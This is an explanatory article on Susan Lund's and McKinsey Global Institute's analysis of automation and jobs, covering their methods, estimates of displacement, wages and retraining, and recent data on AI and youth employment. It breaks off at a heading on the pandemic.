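# Susan Lund on automation: enough jobs, but a difficult transition for workers

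## Who is Susan Lund and what does she say about automation?

Susan Lund is an American economist who for many years helped lead the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), the economics research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company. Between 2017 and 2021, she and her colleagues published a series of studies on how automation would affect employment. In these studies, automation includes robots, which do physical work, and artificial intelligence (AI), software that does calculation and other mental work. Lund argued that machines would take over much of the work people then did, but that growing economies would still provide enough jobs. She saw the danger in the number of people who would have to switch to a different kind of work.

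She holds a doctorate in applied economics from Stanford University and a first degree in economics from Northwestern, according to the World Bank's *Susan Lund*, an undated staff profile. At MGI she did research and advised companies and policymakers. She wrote about trade and financial markets as well as automation. According to the biography printed with her article *Remote working is here to stay. But who will be doing it?*, she was a McKinsey partner for more than 20 years. She then joined the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies in developing countries. IFC's *Our Management Team* (2024) lists her as vice president for economics and private sector development. She had left that post by September 2025, when IFC's *Organizational Structure* (2025) listed it as vacant, although the World Bank profile still gives her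 old title.

### Her position in 2017

Lund joined a public argument shaped by two estimates. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford had found that machines could technically do a large share of existing jobs. MGI itself had estimated in January 2017 that technology that had already been demonstrated could automate about half of the world's paid work activities. Many people read such figures as a warning of mass joblessness, which John Maynard Keynes had named "technological unemployment" almost a century earlier. Tyson and Lund (2017), in *Rage against the machine?*, called the fear misplaced. (Laura Tyson, a Berkeley professor, once chaired the US President's Council of Economic Advisers.) They made the traditional argument that new technology raises productivity and incomes, and that people spend the extra income, which creates demand for labor.

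"'Will there be enough jobs?' is not the right question," Lund said in an interview that The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, published on November 29, 2017. She said the right question was how to manage the transition for people who lose their jobs. By this she meant retraining and income support, as well as practical help such as career coaching, or transport and child care during job interviews.

Lund thought the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) had answered the question about the number of jobs. In *How will automation affect jobs, skills, and wages?*, an MGI podcast about the same research, she said the results showed "quite convincingly" that a lack of jobs was not the problem. Her preferred question depends on that answer. Her position contains four separate claims, which are not equally well supported.

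Lund and her colleagues argued, with varying confidence, that by 2030 most countries would have enough work overall for the people who want it. Tyson and Lund wrote in their article that enough new jobs were "likely" to appear. McKinsey Global Institute's *Jobs lost, jobs gained* (2017), the long study behind the article, is more guarded. It concludes that job creation *can* offset automation, given sufficient growth, innovation and investment, and that some advanced economies would need extra investment to reduce the risk of a job shortage.

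**Large and possibly fast changes of occupation.** MGI distinguishes displacement, in which a worker loses a job because machines do the work, from an occupational transition, in which a worker moves into a different category of occupation. A nurse who changes specialty, Lund's example in the podcast, has not made a transition in this sense. A truck driver or factory worker who goes into construction or health care has, and will usually need formal training first. MGI's range of 75 million to 375 million people facing such a move by 2030 became the project's most quoted figure.

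Lund expected automation to put pressure on wages in two ways. One is wage polarization, in which jobs grow at the top and bottom of the pay scale while those in the middle decline. She thought this pattern might continue in the United States and some other countries. The other is that displaced workers who fail to acquire new skills compete for a shrinking pool of low-skill jobs. If they search for long, this raises frictional unemployment, which exists because people need time to find and qualify for available jobs. Lund acknowledged that little modeling supported these expectations. MGI counted jobs at existing wage levels and did not estimate how pay in any occupation would change. She said that as an economist she would "have to believe", from supply and demand, that wages might fall.

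New jobs may appear far from where displaced workers live. The 2017 study mentions this geographic mismatch only briefly, in a sentence that lists it with gender stereotypes about work as things that could slow the transition. It became a main theme two years later, when MGI studied US localities.

The four can fail separately. If everyone stayed employed but wages fell, for instance, Lund would have been right about jobs and right to worry about pay. Total employment could also hold up while particular towns lost their residents.

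### The texts

Five texts carry the argument, and Lund's part in them differs.

- **December 2017:** *Jobs lost, jobs gained*, MGI's study of automation and labor demand in 46 countries. Lund is the second of eight named authors, after James Manyika, then MGI's chairman.
- **December 7, 2017:** *Rage against the machine?*, the opinion article she wrote with Tyson for Project Syndicate, which distributes commentary to newspapers.
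- **Around the same time:** the MGI podcast, in which she and her fellow author Michael Chui answer questions about the study.
- **July 2019:** MGI's report on the future of work in US localities, with Lund as first-named author.
- **February 2021:** MGI's report on work after the pandemic, again with Lund as first-named author.

Susan Lund gives her views in her own words only in the article, the podcast and her interviews. Teams wrote the reports, so a sentence in them may not be hers.

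### How MGI gets its numbers

The later reports follow the method of the 2017 calculation, which looks at the activities within each job. Few people do only one thing at work, so whether a machine can do a job rarely has a yes-or-no answer. MGI therefore breaks about 800 occupations into some 2,000 distinct work activities. A McKinsey presentation by Kane (2017), *A future that works*, gives the example of retail salespeople, whose activities include greeting customers.

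Next, the analysts ask which human capabilities each activity requires and compare these with what existing technology can do. Kane's list of capabilities includes sensing and reasoning about emotions, fine motor skills and navigation. Greeting a customer takes social and emotional skills, and people were well ahead of machines in these in 2017. Taking payment involves processing a transaction, which Chui counted among the predictable work that machines were likely to take over. On this basis, MGI found that machines could take over all the activities in under 5 percent of occupations, and at least 30 percent of the activities in about 60 percent of occupations. The rest of the calculation depends on these ratings, which reflect the technology of the time. For example, Chui said in the podcast that machines did not yet understand natural language as well as the median person, which was true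 in 2017 but no longer is.

The third step estimates how quickly companies will adopt automation that is technically possible. MGI considers the cost of developing and installing a system, local wages, benefits other than saved labor, and whether regulators and the public will accept it. Wages matter a great deal because MGI assumes, as Lund explained in the podcast, that companies do not automate until the machine costs no more than the labor it replaces. The same checkout machine therefore makes sense in a high-wage country years before it does in a low-wage one. In MGI's middle case, automation by 2030 displaces 9 percent of current work activities in India and 26 percent in Japan. Social norms can also hold back adoption even where the technology works. Lund's example was the airline cockpit, which still has two pilots although they spend little of the flight flying.

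Worldwide, this step produces a range from almost zero to 30 percent of working hours automated between 2016 and 2030. MGI mostly uses its midpoint scenario of 15 percent, which is halfway between the slowest and fastest cases. Nothing in the method makes this the most likely outcome.

MGI then converts hours into "jobs" using the full-time equivalent (FTE), the work of one full-time worker. In the midpoint scenario, MGI describes about 400 million workers as displaced, which is 15 percent of the projected global workforce of 2.66 billion in 2030. Suppose, as an invented example, that a city has 1,000 full-time salespeople and checkout machines absorb 15 percent of their hours. MGI would count 150 displaced FTEs whether 150 people lost their jobs or all 1,000 kept them and spent the freed time advising customers, because an FTE measures the amount of work and cannot show how employers will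 divide up what remains.

MGI compares these losses with new demand for labor from seven sources, including rising incomes, aging populations, and investment in buildings and infrastructure. It estimates that demand under two scenarios. The trendline scenario continues current patterns of spending and investment, and the step-up scenario adds further investment that governments, businesses or households might choose to make. The analysts convert the spending into full-time equivalents for the same 800 or so occupations.

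The last step is to compare losses and gains within each of 58 broad occupational categories, such as sales workers, which includes both retail and online sales. If demand in the imaginary city creates 100 new sales jobs while machines take over the work of 150 people, the category shrinks by 50, and 50 people have to find a different kind of work. The other 100 displaced workers can, in principle, take the new sales jobs. This is why MGI estimates 400 million displaced workers but only 75 million occupational transitions in the same scenario. The number of transitions therefore depends on how the analysts define the categories. A shop assistant who learns to sell online stays in the same category, but if MGI had made online selling a separate category, the move would have counted as a transition.

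Lund's favored historical example, the American bank teller, shows how the activity-by-activity calculation can miss jobs that automation helps create. Cash machines took over much of tellers' work in the 1980s, and a count of automated hours would have shown a heavy loss. But as Lund explained in the podcast, the machines also made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened many more of them. The number of tellers rose for some 20 years, while their work shifted from handling cash to selling accounts and credit cards. The calculation also leaves out the jobs created when newly employed people spend their pay, which Lund gave as a reason to think the count of new jobs incomplete. (MGI ran a separate macroeconomic model to capture such interactions.) She acknowledged that further automation, in the form of internet banking, had begun to reduce the number of tellers.

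### Scenarios, and who pays for them

MGI states that "the intent of this research is not to forecast." Its scenarios range from 10 million workers displaced by automation by 2030 in the slowest case to 800 million in the fastest, so almost any outcome would fall within the range. Testing the work against later events therefore means testing its assumptions, such as how fast companies adopt the technology and how quickly displaced people find new jobs.

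This caution is missing where Tyson and Lund wrote that 75 million to 375 million workers "will need to" change occupational categories, and the summary at the front of MGI's own study has the same wording. That range runs only from the study's midpoint scenario to its fastest one. The slowest scenario, with fewer than 10 million transitions, appears in the study's overview table, but MGI chose not to highlight it because the effect was so small. That choice is defensible for a study meant to help governments prepare, but it makes the middle of the range look like the minimum.

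McKinsey, which owns MGI, sells advice to companies, including advice on how to automate. It has an obvious interest in the idea that automation is coming, that it is profitable, and that careful planning can manage the disruption. MGI responds that McKinsey's partners fund its research and that no business, government or other institution commissions it. This means no client can order a conclusion, but it does not make MGI independent of McKinsey. The partners' money comes from consulting, McKinsey consultants sit on the project teams, and the teams draw on the firm's industry experts. Lund also advised companies while she did the research.

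This interest matters most where the calculation rests on MGI's own judgment, as with its ratings of what machines can do and its guesses about adoption. It doesn't show that the numbers are wrong, and it is unclear which way it would push them, since both alarm and reassurance can sell consulting. The case studies should be read with similar care. Tyson and Lund presented AT&T's retraining program as a model and disclosed that one of them sat on the company's board. Lund praised the same program in the podcast, where nobody mentioned the board seat.

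## Why does she expect enough jobs overall?

Lund expects there to be enough work. She uses what happened after earlier inventions to explain how automation can add jobs, and cites MGI's 2017 estimate of future demand for labor as evidence that it could add enough of them by 2030.

### The historical cases

In McKinsey Global Institute's *What can history teach us about technology and jobs?*, a podcast about the 2017 study, Lund uses the Ford Model T to explain how cheaper goods raise demand. Between 1909 and 1915, the number of cars produced per worker rose from 8 to 21, and the price fell from $950 to $440. If sales had stayed the same, Ford would have needed fewer than half its workers. But sales grew so much that car industry employment rose. This takes a very large increase in demand, because a company whose workers each make 2.6 times as many cars needs extra staff only if it sells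 more than 2.6 times as many.

Food is different, because people can eat only so much. American farms became far more productive, and agriculture's share of US employment fell from 60 percent in 1850 to less than 5 percent by 1970. Total employment still grew, because people spent their rising incomes on other things. Richard Cooper, a Harvard economist who joined Lund in the podcast, gave the example of skiing, an industry whose eventual size nobody had foreseen. Cars and higher incomes brought visitors to the mountains of Vermont and Colorado, and those visitors needed instructors and snow-making machines.

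Lund's main example of unforeseen work is the personal computer. MGI estimated that computers and the internet had created 19.3 million US jobs since 1980 and destroyed 3.5 million, including many typists' jobs. The net gain of 15.8 million equals about a tenth of the 2015 labor force. About 90 percent of the gain was in other industries that use computers, in occupations such as call-center representative, financial analyst and inventory manager. MGI is generous in crediting the computer with all of these jobs. Banks employed financial analysts before 1980, and most call-center workers would presumably have found other jobs if call centers did not exist. The figures are good evidence that technology changes the work people do, but weaker evidence that it raises total employment.

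Lund also compared productivity with employment. In the United States since 1960, both grew in 79 percent of individual years, 95 percent of three-year periods and every ten-year period. Productivity rose while employment fell in 12 percent of individual years, so the two have conflicted, but only for short periods. She found a similar pattern in China, where both grew in 98 percent of ten-year periods.

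This is her strongest historical evidence, but "every ten-year period" makes it sound stronger than it is, because the periods overlap and the years from 1960 to the study's publication contain only five separate decades. The US population also grew throughout, so the number of jobs could rise even in a decade when a smaller share of people had one.

### Seven sources of new work

McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) estimated how many workers seven kinds of spending would require by 2030. The table gives the results in millions of full-time equivalents (FTEs). It combines buildings and infrastructure, which MGI estimated separately.

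| Source of demand | On current trends | Added by extra investment |
|---|---|---|
| Rising incomes | 300–365 | not modeled |
| Health care for aging populations | 50–85 | not modeled |
| Developing and installing technology | 20–50 | not modeled |
| Buildings and infrastructure | 20–80 | 115–200 |
| Renewable energy and energy efficiency | 0–10 | 0–10 |
| Paid services replacing unpaid housework | not modeled | 50–90 |
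| **Total** | **390–590** | **165–300** |

On current trends, most of the new work comes from rising incomes. MGI expected the world's consumers to spend $23 trillion more in 2030 than in 2015, mainly because of growth in emerging economies. It also expected at least 300 million more people aged 65 or over than in 2014, who would need nurses and home health aides. Extra investment would add the most jobs in construction, where MGI thought most countries had built too little. Infrastructure alone needed about $3.3 trillion a year, but actual spending was $2.5 trillion. The last source is the cooking, cleaning and child care that family members, mostly women, now do unpaid. Paying people to do this work would create jobs, but it would also add job seekers if it freed women to look for employment.

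In the midpoint scenario, automation displaces about 400 million FTEs. On current trends, the result is between a shortfall of 10 million jobs and a surplus of 190 million. Extra investment raises the number of new jobs to between 555 million and 890 million, leaving a surplus of 155 million to 490 million.

These balances leave out the growth of the labor force. By 2030, India's labor force alone was expected to grow by 138 million and Mexico's by 15 million, while Germany's and Japan's together were expected to shrink by only 7 million. At the low end of the trend estimate, new jobs do not replace all the displaced ones, so the shortage is much larger than 10 million once new workers are counted. At the high end, India's new workers alone would fill most of the surplus jobs.

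A worldwide total also doesn't show whether each country will have enough jobs, so MGI compared jobs and workers in six countries. Germany and China would have enough jobs on current trends, partly because their workforces were shrinking. India would need the extra investment. The United States, Japan and Mexico would need both that investment and jobs in occupations that did not yet exist.

For these unknown occupations, MGI relied on a historical study, which found that about 0.56 percent of US jobs each year are in new kinds of work. If that rate continued to 2030, new occupations would employ 8 to 9 percent of the workforce, or roughly 210 million to 240 million people worldwide. MGI adds this work to the demand in the table. But the historical rate measures how many people work in new occupations, not how many jobs those occupations add. A print designer who becomes a web designer raises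 the rate but leaves total employment unchanged. For Lund's own country, then, the conclusion that there will be enough jobs depends on investment that nobody had yet committed to and on an uncertain allowance for new occupations, which is a weak basis for the word "likely" in her article with Tyson.

The table's totals can't show whether there would be enough jobs in the fastest scenario, in which automation displaces 800 million FTEs, because MGI calculated the demand for workers on the assumption that automation proceeds at the midpoint pace. Subtracting 800 million from the totals, which gives a shortage of 210 million to 410 million jobs on current trends, is therefore invalid. If machines spread faster, a new hospital or factory would need fewer people, which would make the totals too high. But faster automation would also raise productivity and incomes, and richer consumers would buy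 more, which would make the totals too low. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without a new calculation. MGI nevertheless wrote that it thought there would be demand for all 400 million to 800 million displaced people.

### Three assumptions behind the sum

MGI assumes that every automated hour removes an hour of employment. This "strong assumption", as MGI calls it, probably exaggerates the losses, as the example of bank tellers suggests. Radiology is a more recent example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, said people should stop training radiologists, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* Ten years later, US regulators have cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, and there is a shortage of radiologists. Software finds possible tumors and drafts reports, but a radiologist also checks the patient's history, judges urgency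 and signs off on the result. An aging population also needs more scans, so the case doesn't prove that AI increased the demand for radiologists.

The second assumption is that each source of demand can be estimated separately, ignoring effects that spread through the economy. MGI checked this with its macroeconomic model, in which automation displaces workers, raises productivity and increases investment. In the model, all six countries were at or near full employment by 2030, although wages and unemployment along the way depended on how fast displaced people found work. This check is not fully independent, because it takes its displacement figures from the same midpoint scenario, and models of this type generally assume that wages adjust until most people who want work have it.

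The calculation depends most on the assumption that people would keep their advantage over machines in applying expertise, managing others and dealing with customers. MGI expected these activities to grow while machines took over data processing and predictable physical work. If machines become good at these activities before 2030, they will displace more workers and also do many of the new jobs in the table. MGI warned that progress in machines' ability to understand and produce language could lead to more automation, and sooner, than it had estimated.

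### "This time is different"

Critics of the historical argument say that earlier machines replaced particular skills and left people free to use others, whereas AI may eventually replace nearly all of them. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offer a way to state the disagreement precisely. They treat production as a collection of tasks, each of which a company can assign to a person or a machine. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which reduces the demand for labor. But it also makes production cheaper, so companies expand and need more people for the remaining tasks, as happened at Ford. Companies also create new tasks in which people at first have the advantage, such as software development after the arrival of the computer.

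Whether labor gains or loses depends on the balance between these effects. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks roughly made up for displaced ones in the United States during the four decades after the Second World War. Since the late 1980s, displacement has outpaced the creation of new tasks. Under their framework, new tasks may not appear fast enough, and people may not be better at them than machines.

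If machines could do nearly every task, the effects that protect workers would weaken. Expanding companies would need few extra people, and machines could take over a new task soon after someone invented it. People might still have jobs, because computing power and robots are limited and their owners would use them where they earned the most, but those jobs might pay little. If a machine could do an hour of bookkeeping for one dollar, no employer would pay a human bookkeeper much more than that for the same work. There could be enough jobs overall but too few that paid enough to live on. Cooper thought that in such a future much would depend on who owned the robots.

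When the podcast's host asked whether this time could be different, Lund said that machines would destroy some jobs and lead to others, as before, and that the range of industries affected was not new either. Only the speed might differ, but she saw "absolutely no evidence" that companies were adopting technology faster than they had in the past 50 or 60 years. New systems cost a lot, and most of the benefit comes only after a company redesigns how it works. She allowed that if AI began to improve itself without human input, companies might adopt it faster, and a change that once took many decades could happen in much less time.

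She was more confident than MGI was in the study she was discussing. MGI named a second possible difference, that many industries might automate at the same time. Workers who left farms could go to factories, and later generations could leave factories for services. If every industry cuts staff at once, workers may have no comparable jobs to move to. A reply about speed also doesn't address the worry, based on Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, that even slow automation could end with machines doing the new tasks as well as the old ones.

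### What has happened since

AI has advanced much faster than MGI anticipated in its 2017 ratings. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a Stanford study of AI and employment, notes that AI systems solved 4.4 percent of the problems in a standard programming test in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024. It also cites a 2025 test of economically valuable tasks in which AI matched or beat up to 47 percent of professionals. Systems have improved considerably since then, and AI now does part of the research into new AI. The exception Lund made in 2017 has therefore begun to apply.

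Her claim about adoption is out of date, at least for the use of AI tools. According to Chicago Booth Review, generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. By mid-2025, 46 percent of adults in one US survey used AI language tools at work. Her point about redesigning companies has held up better. The World Bank blog post *Making AI work* compares AI with electricity, which took 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factories first had to reorganize. Companies may also need years to change who does what, even though an employee can start using a chatbot in an afternoon.

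Total employment has so far developed as Lund expected. In the latest version of their study, from August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find no sign of widespread job displacement across the US economy. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6 percent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI. The 3 percent are fewer than 40 people, and the question misses anyone who never got a job because a company decided not to hire.

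Young people are the most likely to be affected in that way. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues use monthly payroll records from ADP, which handles the pay of roughly one in six American workers (Fortune, 2026). They group occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compare how employment has changed across age groups since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in highly exposed occupations is now 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

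The study's headline figure rose from 13 percent in August 2025 to 16 percent that November and 19 percent in August 2026. The first two figures came from comparisons that allowed for company-wide changes, such as a fall in sales, while the newest comes from a simpler comparison of trends, so the three do not form a series. 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the simpler measure stood at 15 percent in July 2025. By that measure, the gap has grown by about four percentage points in a year, mostly because companies hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them.

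The researchers suggest one possible explanation, which Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes on a technology blog. They say AI replaces book knowledge more easily than know-how gained through experience, and new graduates have little experience. But the study does not establish that AI caused the gap. According to Huxiu's account, the researchers acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they allow for education, that part of it began before generative AI was widely used, and that it is larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys. The results also depend more on the choice of statistical model once the researchers account for each company's overall hiring.

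Other economists found no sign of damage in unemployment figures. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey to study the summer of 2026, when they thought an effect might first be visible. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rate for older graduates or for young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

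The two studies can both be right. A graduate who cannot find a programming job and works in a restaurant instead adds to the gap that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues measure, but is not unemployed. That would fit Lund's general view that there is enough work but people have to change what they do. It fits her examples less well. MGI expected computer specialists to be among the growing occupations, and Lund cited more than three million call-center workers as proof that computers create jobs, but employment among young Americans is now declining in both software development and customer service.

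## Why does she think moving workers to new jobs is the hard part?

Lund expected enough jobs by 2030, but many of them would be jobs that displaced workers didn't know how to do. In MGI's 2017 scenarios, automation displaces 400 million to 800 million people, and 75 million to 375 million of them (3 to 14 percent of the global workforce) have to move to a different occupational category.

### Who has to change occupation

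New jobs in the same category absorb most of the displaced workers, but when displacement doubles, the number who have to switch categories increases fivefold. Once the new jobs are filled, every additional displaced worker has to leave the category. In the imaginary city with 100 new sales jobs, 50 of the 150 displaced salespeople had to leave sales. If machines took over the work of 300 salespeople and demand stayed the same, 200 would have to leave.

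The other 325 million people displaced in the midpoint scenario have an easier transition, but they also have to find a new job, possibly in another town.

Rich countries have about 17 percent of the projected 2030 workforce but account for some 47 million of the 75 million job transitions in the midpoint scenario. In the United States, 16 million to 54 million people, or up to 32 percent of the workforce, would have to switch jobs. The upper figure is 46 percent in Japan and only 6 percent in India, where low wages reduce the savings from automation. China has the most people at risk, up to 102 million, but it managed a bigger shift between 1990 and 2015, when a third of its workforce left farming.

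Economies have coped with moves on that scale before, but the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) thinks this one is harder because many of the workers who have to move are in the middle of their careers. Most of the earlier moves were made by young people leaving farms for factory jobs in the cities. In an MGI podcast with Richard Cooper, Lund said that people with children and mortgages could not go back to college for two years. MGI found few precedents for retraining such people in large numbers.

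Cooper was less worried. He pointed out that workers also retire and enter the labor force every year, so part of the change is training newcomers for different jobs. Rough arithmetic supports him. If a working life lasts 40 years, about a third of the workforce retires in the 14 years from 2016 to 2030. Retirements could in principle cover the 10 percent of American workers who have to switch in the midpoint scenario, as long as shrinking occupations stopped recruiting. They could hardly cover 32 percent, and the people who retire do not necessarily work in the occupations that machines take over. Slower recruitment also shifts the burden to young people, and the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggests that this may already be happening.

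Cooper gave the US military as an example of successful midcareer change. Its career members typically leave after 20 years, at around 40, and find civilian jobs. Some, such as submariners trained in nuclear propulsion, take a valuable skill with them. A cashier whose store installs checkout machines has no such advantage, and Cooper accepted that some people in their forties would find retraining very hard.

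### Why the speed of re-employment matters

Lund's worry about wages comes partly from MGI's macroeconomic model of six countries. MGI ran the model several times and varied how long displaced people stay out of work, using historical data as a guide.

If displaced workers find work within a year, employment holds up throughout and wages grow faster than in the model's baseline, which excludes the additional automation. If some of them take years, unemployment rises in the short to medium term and then falls, but slower wage growth leaves average wages in 2030 below the baseline, though not necessarily below their 2017 level.

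The longer displaced workers take to find new jobs, the more of them are unemployed at any time. If automation displaced 400 million people evenly over 14 years, about 29 million would lose their jobs each year. If each search took a year, about 1 percent of the global workforce would be out of work at any time, on top of ordinary unemployment. If it took three years, the share would be 3 percent, or more than 6 percent in the fastest scenario. A country has more influence over how long people search than over how quickly the technology improves.

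In MGI's model, the economy returns to full employment by 2030 however slowly workers find jobs. This result deserves less weight because it depends a good deal on the type of model, which MGI describes as supply-side. Supply-side models generally calculate how much an economy can produce from its workers, capital and technology, and assume that in the long run there will be buyers for the output. They leave little room for a lasting shortage of spending, in which companies don't hire because they can't sell more. Unemployment is therefore temporary by assumption, and we can't use the model to find out whether it might become permanent.

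MGI mentions both possibilities outside the model, warning that lower wages could reduce spending and long-term growth, and that some displaced workers might not find new work "quickly, or at all." Tyson and Lund also put government policies to sustain demand first among their remedies, and these would be unnecessary if full employment reliably returned by itself. So the model is better evidence for Lund's warning about slow transitions than for her confidence about jobs. Even the warning is conditional, because MGI chose the speeds of re-employment and did not predict them.

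### What happens to pay

MGI sorted occupations by current pay and looked at which ones grew. In the United States and other rich countries, most of the growth is in high-wage occupations. Some low-wage occupations, such as nursing and teaching assistants, also grow, while a wide range of middle-wage ones decline. David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already described this wage polarization for earlier decades. China and India have the opposite pattern. As they become richer, they need many more salespeople and teachers, who earn middle wages there.

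The study also estimated the percentage change in the number of jobs between 2016 and 2030 by the education they require. In each range below, the first number is the estimate under current spending trends and the second is the estimate with extra investment.

| Education required | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Less than secondary school | −14 to −12 | +2 to +8 |
| Secondary school | −12 to −2 | +11 to +32 |
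| Two-year degree | −5 to −2 | +22 to +46 |
| College degree | +6 to +12 | +38 to +54 |
| Advanced degree | +9 to +11 | +73 to +79 |

Extra investment makes the biggest difference to Americans who finished secondary school but went no further. It reduces the drop in jobs open to them from 12 percent to 2 percent, largely because building houses, roads and power plants takes many construction workers, who earn mid-level wages and mostly don't need a degree.

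MGI assumed that relative wages would stay at current levels, so these results are a poor guide to what the jobs will pay. Care work may stop being low-paid if hospitals and families compete for too few workers, but pay may fall if thousands of former clerks apply for the same jobs.

Lund argues from history that pressure on wages can last. In the first half of the 1800s, she said in the podcast, British productivity kept growing while real wages for a whole class of workers were flat for about 40 years. Wages eventually caught up, but MGI notes that conditions eased only after substantial policy reforms. Lund saw something similar in the United States, where the real wages of workers who produce goods had stagnated since 1970 even as productivity soared.

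Forty years is a whole working life, so someone who entered a mill at 15 could have retired, or more likely died, before the gains arrived. The example fits poorly with a model in which the labor market recovers by 2030, and it is the best reason to take Lund's fears seriously even if she was right about the number of jobs. It shows only that automation can hold down wages for decades despite productivity growth, not that it must.

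McKinsey's *A new future of work*, published in 2024, projects a different kind of polarization, in which demand for low-wage occupations in Europe and the United States also falls. There could then be more high-wage jobs than people qualified for them, and too many people competing for the low-wage jobs that remain. This would make the transition harder than in the 2017 study, because displaced workers who fail to move up would have fewer low-wage jobs to take instead.

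### New jobs in the wrong places

National totals can hide another obstacle, which Lund and her colleagues examined in MGI's 2019 report on US localities. They sorted more than 3,000 counties and 315 cities into 13 types by economy and population, including the largest cities, fast-growing technology centers, suburbs, college towns, retirement areas, manufacturing towns and struggling rural counties.

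Cashiers and office clerks work almost everywhere, so automation removes some jobs in almost every place. The new jobs are much more concentrated. The report expected about 60 percent of US job growth up to 2030 to be in 25 cities, while many rural counties would see little growth or lose jobs. A laid-off clerk in a shrinking county may be able to learn hospital work but have no hospital nearby that is hiring.

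Americans once dealt with such gaps by moving, but they increasingly stay put. According to the report, 6.1 percent moved to another county or state in 1990, compared with 3.6 percent in 2017. People in declining areas often own houses that would not sell for enough to buy a home in a booming city, and they may depend on relatives for child care.

The risk also differs between people in the same place. Workers with no more than a secondary education were four times as likely as those with a college degree to hold a highly automatable job. Hispanic and Black workers were more exposed than white workers because they were more likely to work in occupations such as food service, production and office support.

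The 2017 study recommends restoring mobility, but David Autor's *Work of the Past, Work of the Future* (2019) gives a reason to doubt that moving to a big city helps the people who most need help. In the decades after the Second World War, American cities had plenty of middle-wage factory and office jobs for workers without degrees, and paid them considerably more than they could earn elsewhere. Most of those jobs have gone. Urban workers without degrees now more often work as cleaners, cooks or security guards, and they have lost much of their wage advantage over similar workers outside the cities.

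Big cities still offer graduates an advantage. An engineer from a declining town would probably gain from moving to Seattle, but a former machine operator might earn only slightly more there and pay far more for housing. Even though new jobs are concentrated in a few cities, whether displaced workers should move there depends largely on whether they have the skills to get the better jobs.

### Can governments and companies make the move easier?

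Lund did not want to slow automation down. MGI argued that doing so would sacrifice the growth that creates new jobs. It called instead for efforts that in many countries might have to match the Marshall Plan, the American program to rebuild Europe after the Second World War. It proposed keeping demand strong, retraining workers in midcareer, making it easier to change jobs and places, and supporting people's incomes during the transition.

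Tyson and Lund were most specific about training. They wanted courses that last weeks or months, with financial support for those who take them, and short credentials that people can accumulate. They also suggested paid apprenticeships on the German model for middle-aged workers, and tax incentives for small companies to train their staff. Governments and companies would have to reverse direction, since public spending on training had fallen in most rich countries over two decades and American companies had also cut theirs. Because people would change employers more often, they also wanted benefits such as health care and retirement savings to move with workers.

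This remedy does not fit well with MGI's own figures, because the fastest-growing American jobs mostly require at least a college degree, which takes years to earn. Short courses can prepare people for construction, technical work or lower-paid health care jobs, but few cashiers will become engineers that way. Lund said in the podcast that not everyone needs to go to college and that technical training would be important. That is sensible, but it leaves most of the best-paid new work to people who already have degrees.

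Lund's two models of good practice were Sweden and Germany. Swedish employers pay a small amount per worker into privately run job-security councils. When a company lays people off, a council assigns them a caseworker, helps them look for openings and pays for retraining if they need it. Germany provides similar help through public agencies, which it reorganized in the early 2000s under the Hartz reforms. Lund credited the reforms with helping to cut unemployment from over 11 percent to about 3.5 percent.

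The German figure is weaker evidence than she suggested. The Hartz reforms also cut benefits for the long-term unemployed, which pushed some people into poorly paid jobs, and economists still disagree about how much of the fall in unemployment the reforms caused. And a low unemployment rate does not show that many people learned a new occupation.

One doubter was Lund's colleague Bill Schaninger, then a senior partner at McKinsey, who objected in 2021 that real reskilling rarely works. In research on American programs, the results are more mixed and depend a good deal on the kind of program.

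The results for ordinary public training are poor. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) reports a study that randomly assigned people at US job centers to different levels of help. Individual career counseling raised earnings, but adding an offer of paid training made no clear difference over the following 30 months. Part of that time was spent in the courses, so a longer study might show better results. These findings support the practical help that Lund recommended, such as coaching, more than they support the courses.

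Training for a particular industry has done better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviews randomized trials of programs that prepare low-wage workers for jobs in fields such as health care and information technology. The programs raised participants' earnings, often by more than a tenth, mainly by getting them into better-paid jobs. But the programs screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, and many participants were young, so it's hard to know whether the same courses would work for a 50-year-old machine operator who did not choose to change career.

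The closest evidence on such workers comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman compared similar workers who did or did not get help partly by luck, because some government investigators approved more applications than others. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years. Their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period, perhaps because their new skills lost value too. In the hardest-hit regions, the program also made people more likely to change industry and move somewhere with better prospects, which is what Lund hoped for. Congress let the program's authority to admit new groups of workers lapse in 2022.

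Retraining, then, can work for displaced adults, but nobody has shown that it works for tens of millions of them. Someone also has to guess which occupations will still be hiring when the course ends. A short programming course, for example, looked like one of the safer choices in 2017 but looks less safe now.

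## What did the pandemic change in her analysis?

In 2017 Lund and her colleagues expected low-wage service jobs to employ some of the people automation displaced. They dropped that expectation in McKinsey Global Institute's *The future of work after COVID-19*, published in February 2021. The study covers China, India and six rich countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, France, Germany and Spain.

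### Sorting jobs by physical closeness

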